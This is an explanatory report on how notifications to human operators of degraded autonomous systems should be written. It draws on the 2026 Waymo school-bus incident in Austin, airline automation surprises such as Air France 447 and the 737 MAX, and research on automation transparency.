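# Telling a Human Operator That an Autonomous System Is Degraded: What an Informed Authorisation Decision Needs

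## What an operator is asked to decide when an autonomous system is degraded

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless taxi, an aircraft on autopilot or a software agent that places orders. Most still have an operator, who supervises the system and can permit, refuse or take over an action. The operator matters most when autonomy is degraded, meaning the system still works but with fewer abilities, less reliable inputs or narrower permission than normal. A notification is a message that tells the operator about such a change. Some notifications only inform, while others, called authorisation requests, ask the operator to permit or refuse a specific action. Designers of cockpits, control rooms, weapons and cars have had to write such messages, and AI agents that ask before they act now send them too.

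### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and both of its stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were out. An empty driverless Jaguar run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who give its cars information or advice. Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. One more car followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

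These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB released them as preliminary on 3 March 2026 and has not determined a probable cause. The weather was clear and the road dry, in full daylight. The release leaves out what the agent saw, how long the agent took, and whether the agent knew that "No" would send the car forward. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can view live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and they can rewind the feeds. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time of the reply, which might have suggested to someone glancing at a video feed that the bus was not loading. That is a guess, and the investigation may rule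 it out.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an evaluation of how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, and in December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo explained the fault in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, so a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of the way. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the morning on East Oltorf Street.

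Regulators now doubt that the fix was enough. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, a check on whether a recall cured its defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after the date Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In the same article, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA also aims to find what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB is investigating another Austin passing, on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

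The recall and the January incident seem to involve different problems. The recall dealt with how the software weighed the factors for moving. In January the car stopped, sent a question and moved after a person answered it. If the final investigation confirms that order of events, the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended and the car would still have passed the bus.

### Four things that one message can confuse

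*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), a proposal for controlling software agents, distinguishes capability, operational feasibility, authority and the authorisation of a single action. A system may be able to do something it should not do, and it may have general permission for something that is currently impossible. These distinctions fit the Austin case well.

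Capability is what the system can do at all. A Waymo can drive past a stationary bus without hitting it, and according to the recall filing, the sensors stayed fully functional while cars did so. Feasibility is whether the system can do something here and now. Passing the bus was feasible on East Oltorf Street, since the other cars did it. Authority is what the system may currently do without asking. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, so the car had no authority to pass, even if the lane was clear. Authorisation is narrower still and concerns whether one specific move may go ahead.

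The prompt named none of these. It asked the agent only to identify what was there, but the answer also settled whether the car was allowed to pass, since a car may pass a parked bus but not one with its signals on. "No" therefore seems to have worked as an authorisation. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, wrote in its letter to him that its agents suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. This arrangement is more explicit, because the agent at least knows that the reply gives permission.

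Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes its agents as answering specific requests for information, with advice that the driving system "can decide to use or reject". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies gave similar assurances, and it challenges them with the Austin case, in which the car acted on wrong advice. That is a senator's reading, and the NTSB has made no such finding. Still, the right to reject advice seems to be of little use when the car has asked because it could not settle the matter itself. To reject a wrong "No", the software would need independent evidence that the signals were on, and if that evidence were strong enough, it would not have needed to ask.

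Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that supplying one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests one could argue that a Waymo drops from Level 4 automation, which needs no human supervision within its operating area, to Level 2, which does, for the few tens of seconds it waits for help. The dispute is partly about legal liability. For the design of the message, the agent's legal status matters less than whether the agent knows what their answer will cause the vehicle to do.

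Permission can also go out of date. In Shajari's example, a trading program's order is approved, but new evidence lowers the program's trading limit while the order waits in a queue. Shajari's prototype raises a counter each time the program's authority changes, and a final check rejects any order that carries an old number. An answer about a school bus can go out of date in the same way, because it holds only while the lights stay as they were when the agent looked. Zoox, another of the seven companies, told Markey's office that its robotaxis would not act on stale guidance that conflicts with reality. Shajari tested the prototype only on simulated trades, so it provides no evidence about vehicles, but the four-way distinction does not depend on it.

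### How autonomy degrades

The operator also needs to know what kind of problem the system has, because a good response to one kind can be a poor response to another.

Sensor trust, the extent to which the readings a system acts on can be relied on at a given moment, is separate from sensor health, because a sensor can work perfectly and still give a reading that nobody should rely on. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* carried a Waymo statement about the earlier incident that prompted NHTSA's evaluation in October 2025. The company said its car had approached the bus from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. No part was broken, so a status panel that showed every sensor as healthy would have been accurate but misleading.

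The link between the system and the operator can drop. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a vehicle which cannot reach its remote agent in time will go to a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. His report identifies a weakness in this plan, which assumes that the vehicle can pull over safely without the agent's guidance.

An autonomous system can encounter a situation its designers did not plan for. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA. The company tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy.

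Finally, someone can withdraw permission from a system whose capabilities have not changed. After problems that included driving around construction zones, Waymo's safety committee restricted its cars' use of freeways until it could find and address the causes. A restricted car could still physically take the on-ramp but no longer had the authority to do so. According to NHTSA, Waymo began to update the software on 16 June 2026 and to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

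The last two kinds often come together, and Shajari's paper sets out the connection. Suppose a firm has tested a trading program and approved it for certain levels of market volatility and liquidity. A severe disruption hits the market. The test results are as sound as ever, but they no longer describe the conditions in which the program is trading. In the paper's notation a piece of evidence $e$ supports the program's authority at time $t$ only if

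$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)$$

where $X_t$ stands for the current state of the program and its surroundings. When the second condition fails, the program's authority may shrink to smaller positions, to trades that a human must approve, or to recommendations only. Nothing in the program itself has changed, and an operator who goes looking for a malfunction will not find one.

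Many pairs of authorities also cannot be ranked by how permissive they are. Shajari writes $A \preceq B$ when authority $A$ is no more permissive than authority $B$ in any respect that the rules govern, which implies that $B$ allows every request that $A$ allows. Suppose one taxi may use freeways but not drive in heavy rain, and another may drive in heavy rain but not use freeways. Neither has more authority than the other. A notification that reads "operating with reduced authority" would be true of both and would give the operator very little information for the decision.

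### What the operator needs to know

Human-factors researchers call what the operator needs situation awareness. The usual account comes from Mica Endsley, who in the 1990s divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a scene, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before it, so a person who misses an element will probably misunderstand the scene. They can also perceive every element and still fail to foresee the outcome.

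In Austin, the elements to perceive were a bus, red lights and extended stop arms. Understanding them meant recognising that children were boarding and that traffic had to wait. Projection meant anticipating that a child might step into the road and that the car would move if the answer was "No". The prompt covered the elements and perhaps a little of their meaning, but nothing in its wording directed the agent to projection, where the danger was.

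Remote work makes this harder. Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and in February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. An agent therefore has to build all three levels from the prompt and the video, without knowing what a driver watching the road would already have seen, such as the bus pulling up ten seconds ago. Transmission delay is a small part of the difficulty. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, far less than the time a person needs to read a question and look at a street.

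To make an informed decision, the operator needs to know what has changed, what the system proposes to do, what could go wrong, what will happen if no answer comes, and how long there is to answer. The first three correspond fairly closely to Endsley's levels. An operator who does not know what has changed is open to automation surprise, in which the system's behaviour is unexpected because the operator did not know its state. The last two concern the terms of the decision, and designers can easily leave them out because they already know the answers.

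The safe default is what the system does if the operator doesn't answer, and designers choose it so that silence does the least harm. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would execute a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. An agent who knows this can stay silent while still unsure. The time budget runs from the notification to the moment after which the answer no longer matters. The agent in Austin probably had plenty of time, because the car was already standing still and waiting for the bus to fold in its stop arms would have caused only a short delay. The NTSB has not published whether the agent knew this.

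An informed decision requires the operator to know all five things, but the message need not supply them all. Training can cover the safe default, and a camera feed can show what changed better than a sentence would. An informed operator will sometimes still choose badly, and an agent who knew none of the five things could have typed "Yes" in Austin and been right. The wording the NTSB quoted implies only the first of the five, that the car had met something it could not classify. A rewritten prompt could have stated the other four in a few more words.

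### Where the designers part

Designers broadly agree that operators should have good information when they make decisions, but disagree about how to achieve this. Some would show operators more about what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Others would show how likely each reading or piece of advice is to be right, so that operators know how far to trust it. A third group would ask operators to make only the few decisions that need a person, and rely on a safe default for the others.

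Which of them is right depends largely on three factual questions. Can people use the added information in the seconds or minutes they have? Do they keep checking after the hundredth request, or start approving by habit? Can anyone believe a system's account of its own state and reasons, particularly when the system is degraded?

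## Automation surprise: when the system changes and the operator does not know

An operator who does not know that a system has changed will judge it by its earlier state. Most of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, where pilots have supervised automated flight for decades and recorders preserve what happened second by second. Aviation researchers use the term "mode awareness" for knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. A mode is a set of rules that the automation follows, such as those for holding an altitude or climbing at a fixed rate, and an airliner has many modes.

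### How a surprise builds up

An automation surprise begins when the automation changes mode or loses a protection it normally provides. Sometimes the pilot caused the change several minutes earlier by entering a number, and sometimes the system switches by itself because it has reached a target or is correcting an unsafe speed. The display marks the change with a small label, or by removing something from the screen, or not at all, and the pilot still believes the system is in its old state. The aircraft can fly exactly the same way in both modes for a while, so its behaviour does not reveal the mistake until the modes require different actions. Then the aircraft does something unexpected, or the pilot does something that would have been right in the old state but is wrong in the new one.

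Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an incident on a Boeing 737-300 in which nothing had broken. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not correct the cruise altitude in the flight computer. When they reached the displayed point for starting the descent, the aircraft stayed level. While they worked out why, their speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once they started down, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

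Five years later, Woods and Sarter (1998) argued in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the user has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. They also found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays. A pilot who finds out this way has already used part of the time budget.

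### What pilots missed in the simulator

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and received 135 replies. An earlier survey by Earl Wiener had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still surprised by its automation, and the 737 pilots gave similar ratings. Sarter and Woods also asked for specific incidents. Thirty-eight reports concerned how the computer calculates a climb or descent, and 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In the most common of these mode changes, the pilot selects a climb or descent rate too high to keep the airspeed in range, so the automation stops holding that rate and switches to another mode.

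Only three pilots wrote about partial failures, but their reports describe the situation closest to degraded autonomy. After such a failure, they could not tell which subsystems were still active or how the failure might affect the current mode. There may be so few reports only because partial failures are rare.

About 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, and they may have been those with the most to complain about. Sarter and Woods therefore watched ten crews in 15 training sessions, saw the same kinds of difficulty, and then ran an experiment with 20 pilots. Fourteen already flew automated cockpits and had about 1,000 hours in them on average. The other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each pilot flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both copilot and air traffic control. The researchers placed events at points where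 pilots had had trouble in the earlier studies, and questioned the pilots during quiet stretches. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting it. Three of them realised they had left this out when asked directly, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Of the four who answered correctly at once, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason.

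During a simulated final approach, Sarter and Woods cut the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The pointer and guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display, as they would in the real aircraft, while the simulated aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. About half could say what the loss meant. The researchers concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to announce a problem.

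Only five of the 20 pilots expected both autothrottle indications that appear during the take-off roll, and three could name neither. Seven did not know any way to disengage the automatic approach mode once it had captured the beam, which they might need to do if air traffic control told them to turn away from another aircraft.

These figures are not failure rates for ordinary flights, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult moments and a pilot who gives an incomplete answer might still do the right thing in flight. The comparison between the groups is perhaps more informative, because a thousand hours in the cockpit had not filled most of the gaps in pilots' knowledge. The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks, although they also forgot less often to switch on a mode after entering its target.

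*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) surveyed 200 airline pilots, recruited mainly in the Netherlands, and estimated that each experienced about three automation surprises a year on real flights. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one caused damage. The pilot noticed the surprise personally in 89% of cases, while an alerting system caught 7% and a colleague 5%. That seems to fit Woods and Sarter's claim about late discovery, but only loosely, since a pilot can notice a surprise on a display as well as in the aircraft's motion. The survey could not count surprises that nobody discovered.

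Of the pilots who described an event, 63% named a system malfunction as a cause. The paper attributes this to a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems rarely fail. That is a large inference, and some of those pilots may have been right. Either way, many could not tell a fault from correct behaviour in a mode they did not expect, and a notification should make clear which has occurred.

### Air France 447

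On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), in which the BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from its recorders.

The A330 measures airspeed with three pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them in cloud at 35,000 feet. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two, but the measured speeds are wrong until it does. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. They reject a speed that differs too much from the others, and if the remaining two also differ too much from each other, they reject those as well.

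At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which sets engine power. The speed on the left-hand display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", two sets of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Alternate law removes that protection, but pulling back on the stick still commands the same thing as before, so there is little in the aircraft's response to show that the limit is gone.

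The aircraft alerted the crew to the changes. An autopilot disconnection of this kind brings up a red message with its own alarm, and the loss of autothrust brings up an amber one. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". He then read out the messages in what the BEA calls a disorganised manner. The crew therefore had the correct name for the new state almost at once, but in the BEA's history of the flight, neither pilot mentions its consequence, that pulling back could now stall the aircraft.

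The pilot flying had already pulled back on the stick. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft eventually climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and was valid again by the time the stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51. By then, the danger came from the aircraft's flight path. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the BEA found that the pilots never referred to it.

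The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and these sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. If all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats the angles as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers chose this rule to prevent false alarms. On this flight, the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the measured speeds had become invalid. About half a minute later, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the speeds became valid, and the stall warning sounded again.

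The alarm had stopped while the pilot was pulling back and returned when he pushed forward. The A330 did not display the angle of attack directly, so the pilots had no reading to check the alarm against. No record can show whether this sequence misled them, but it would mislead almost anyone who assumed that the aircraft was safe when the alarm was silent. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

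### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on each, one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had assessed the system that responded to the false reading.

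The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of the two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

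On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off as the aircraft left the ground, and alerts showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. Over the last six minutes or so, MCAS acted more than 20 times, and the crew countered every input except the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

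None of the alerts that the NTSB lists identified MCAS or the faulty sensor. The MAX had an alert for that fault, AOA DISAGREE, which should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. It did not work on most of the aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional gauge, as Boeing acknowledged in May 2019, so it worked only where the airline had bought the gauge. A working alert would have directed the crew to the sensor, but they would still have needed to know that a bad sensor could move the tail.

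A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. They too countered the nose-down movements several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then in effect diagnosed the fault by experiment. He disconnected the electric trim using its two cutout switches, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the symptoms the aircraft had displayed, which were speed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

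The NTSB mainly criticised how Boeing had tested the hazard. In a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as a runaway MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The pilots could feel the heavier controls and see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause such a movement, so the pilots faced no stick shaker and no disagreement alerts. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the movement and counter it at once, and that if it continued they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On that basis it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed such assumptions and gave no clear direction about several alerts occurring at once.

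AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, as saying the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The board's seven recommendations included asking the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to set design standards for tools that point a crew to the most urgent action. In 1996 an FAA team had already warned that the variety of secondary alerts in some aircraft could hide the primary failure, as alarm floods do on a larger scale in control rooms. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports for what the crews did, so details may have changed since, but it based its criticism of the simulator tests on Boeing's own safety analysis.

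### A missing meaning and a missing announcement

The A330's computers detected that the airspeeds were unreliable, reduced their own authority and notified the crew, but the notification did not spell out the consequence. "Alternate law" is an accurate name, but it is useful only to someone who can work out, under stress, that it means "the aircraft can now stall if you pull back". A message that put the lost protection first might have served the crew better. According to the NTSB's report, the BEA also found that the successive failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure, so it asked Europe's regulator to study a dedicated warning.

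On the MAX, MCAS kept its full authority while acting on a false reading. The crews received many messages about the side effects but none about the automation that was moving the tail. Better wording alone could not have solved this, because a system can report that a sensor is unreliable only if some part of it has detected the problem. MCAS acted on whichever sensor read high. Yet the speed and altitude alerts show that the aircraft could compare its left and right instruments and report a difference.

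On paper, US certification rules quoted by the NTSB already require a crew alert to give pilots the information they need to identify the condition and determine what to do, and to remain intelligible when several alerts appear at once.

### Training and startle

A serious objection is that well-trained crews should cope with imperfect displays. Flying, an aviation magazine, read the BEA's final report as linking almost all of the events on Air France 447 to crew training and expectations. The report gives that reading a good deal of support. Most of the items in its summary of the accident describe what the crew did or failed to recognise, including inappropriate control inputs and the failure to connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for them.

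According to their training records, all three pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the 2008–2009 season, in a simulated climb shortly after take-off. Air France and Airbus defended the choice of that phase, saying that it was the most critical and that nobody can practise every procedure in every phase of flight. Some Air France pilots told the investigators that the exercise produced no warning messages, because all the simulated air-data units supplied the same wrong speed. On the real flight, the units supplied different speeds, and the messages came one after another. If those pilots remembered correctly, the training had taught crews to recognise a failure that looked quite different on the displays. It is hard to say whether that was a training problem or a display problem.

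Startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden event, probably explains some of the crew's behaviour in the first half-minute. Within seconds of taking over on a dark and previously calm flight deck, the pilot flying moved the stick almost from stop to stop in roll. Startle explains the later minutes less well. The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected and came back about a minute and a half later. He had practised a high-altitude stall in a simulator while training on an older Airbus, but he did not identify this one either. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his return.

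On the MAX, the best evidence for the training reply is the earlier Lion Air crew's success, which suggests that a crew could manage the fault. But the Ethiopian crash shows most clearly why training can't be relied on. In November 2018, four months before that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a bad sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the recorded data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The data also suggest that someone had turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. Five seconds after two brief nose-up inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

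The NTSB did not choose between the two explanations, and asked for changes to design, procedures or training wherever an assumption about pilots had proved unsafe. It also cited research showing that emergencies add to workload and that competing alerts can narrow a person's attention and delay the response. If so, designers have to make notifications that work even when the operator is startled. Training also has limits. Managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems took more time to learn than airlines had for teaching. They also advised that the most important thing to learn is when to switch the automation off, but on Air France 447 the automation had switched itself off.

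## The case for showing the system's state, reasons and expected outcome

Many human-factors researchers conclude from cockpit surprises that operators misjudge automation because they cannot see what it is doing or why. They argue that designers should show operators the system's current actions, the reasons for them, and the outcome it predicts. They call this transparency and expect it to reduce two kinds of mistake. An operator who cannot see how a system arrived at its advice may accept bad advice because the system is usually right, or refuse good advice because it looks strange.

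The argument is especially strong when a system is degraded. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives an example from an earlier model by Lyons, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. If someone compromises the ground sensors, an operator who has seen only the robot's map has no reason to doubt it, but one who knows that the map relies on those sensors can tell that it may be wrong and take over.

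### The three levels

Designers often work from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It sets out what a display must show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Suppose an inspection drone loses satellite positioning on its way to a pumping station and must ask its operator whether to go on.

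Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. The drone might send: "Satellite positioning lost at 14:02. Steering by camera. Permission to continue to the pumping station, 3 km ahead?"

Level 2 adds the system's reasoning, including resource limits, risks and trade-offs between alternatives: "The camera can match the road and river below to the map. The wind has changed, and flying home would use more battery than going on."

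Level 3 adds what the system expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and what remains uncertain: "Expected arrival 14:08, within 20 metres of the landing pad. Fog may reach the river first. If it does, the camera will lose the map and the drone will have to land in a field."

Bhaskara notes that Chen and colleagues allow that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3). For the drone, leaving out the reasons would save the operator from reading two sentences. But the operator would no longer know that flying home is the worse option, and might well order it. Whether the reasons can be left out seems to depend on what else the operator could choose to do.

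The levels also help describe what went wrong on Air France 447. The message "alternate law" gave Level 1 information but left out the consequence, which belonged to Level 3.

The model is incomplete for authorisation requests, though, because none of its three levels covers the safe default or the time budget. A designer could follow it exactly and leave both out, and the drone's messages include neither.

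### Early experiments

Bhaskara reviewed the five experiments that had by then varied how much a system disclosed. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, participants chose between two plans for sending out uncrewed vehicles, one of which the system recommended. When the display gave the system's reasons, participants correctly accepted the recommendation 11% more often, in 87% of cases. When the display also showed what the system was unsure about, they did so in 89% of cases, which was not a reliable difference.

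Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy through a simulated city. The shortest message was "Change to convoy path recommended". A longer version added the reason, dense fog in the area, and the longest also gave the time of the fog report. The time was relevant because fog reported an hour ago might have cleared, but participants had to work out what it implied, and the researchers thought it had created ambiguity. Bhaskara lists this as one of two studies in which additional information made performance worse. In a third study, by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but not when the display also showed uncertainty.

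People in these studies generally did better when given reasons. The results were otherwise mixed, and Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm the operator.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Later reviews have been mostly favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that a systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues and another review by Bhaskara and colleagues both concluded that transparency generally helps. It also summarises *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), which found a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed, better situation awareness and greater dependence on the automation. Wickens co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the 2025 paper, so the summary is well informed but not independent.

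Rajabiyazdi (2023) found much less support for transparency in her doctoral research at the University of Toronto, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She identified 46 eligible randomised experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. She grouped the experiments by how much the display disclosed, so that one comparison covered only those that added a single type of information and changed nothing else. She pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude from them that transparency improves performance on average.

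Her method helps to explain the disagreement. A meta-analysis first converts each experiment's result into a common unit, usually the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual scores. On that scale 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which treats the result $d_i$ of experiment $i$ as

$$d_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

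Here $\mu$ is the average effect across all comparable experiments, $u_i$ is the amount by which the true effect in this experiment differs from the average, and $e_i$ is sampling error. The $u_i$ have a variance $\tau^2$, which is large if transparency helps with some displays and tasks and hurts with others. The average $\mu$ is of limited use to a designer with a new display, who needs to know what that display will do. The prediction interval for a new case is roughly

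$$\hat{\mu} \pm 2\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \text{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

where $\text{SE}(\hat{\mu})$ is the uncertainty about the average. More experiments reduce that uncertainty, but they do not reduce $\tau$, so the average effect can be clearly positive while the interval for the next display still includes harm.

Rajabiyazdi lists 81 studies for the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues and describes their basis for comparing studies as "not specified". According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent's team counted several different things as transparency, including the raw data behind the advice, ratings of the system's own confidence, and instructions about its algorithm. Combining such varied studies can reveal an average benefit that a narrower pool would miss, but that average doesn't describe any particular display. Rajabiyazdi's ten studies may be too few to detect a moderate benefit,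 so her result is weak evidence that transparency fails. When she presented it, she had not yet assessed publication bias or study quality, or pooled the results on trust, workload or situation awareness.

The two results are therefore compatible. Transparency may well help on average, across many displays and tasks, without reliably helping in any particular one. The second point probably matters more to someone writing a notification. In the abstract of a talk to TorCHI, a Toronto group for human–computer interaction, Rajabiyazdi says there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle", and that even similar settings have produced contradictory results.

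Other studies suggest some sources of the variation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Transparency helped when the automation operated individual components, but the benefit did not recur when it carried out whole procedures. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), participants who were good at controlling their attention used the automation more accurately when they saw more, while those with poorer control gained nothing. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deciphering automation transparency* that earlier experiments usually gave people the extra information together with a recommendation. The recommendation may have encouraged people to agree with it.

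Pharmer and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their own first experiment, in which 72 students steered a ship away from collisions with the help of an aid that gave the right direction in 28 of 32 trials. The instructions explained which factors the aid considered, and the students followed its advice more often than those in an earlier study, who had followed the aid's advice 71% of the time. But the aid now also took the rules of navigation into account, so the students may have trusted it more because its advice made more sense to them.

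### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

An operator can become more accurate by accepting more good advice or refusing more bad advice. Refusing bad advice matters more than usual when a system is degraded, but transparency seems to help much less with this than with accepting good advice.

The clearest evidence comes from Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A decision aid recommended one and was right 80% of the time. With low transparency, the display showed how much weight the aid gave each factor. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. When the aid was wrong, it had left out something such as rain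 on the route, or miscalculated its effect. The high-transparency display contained evidence of the mistake, because the rain symbol was missing from the graph or the number beside it was wrong.

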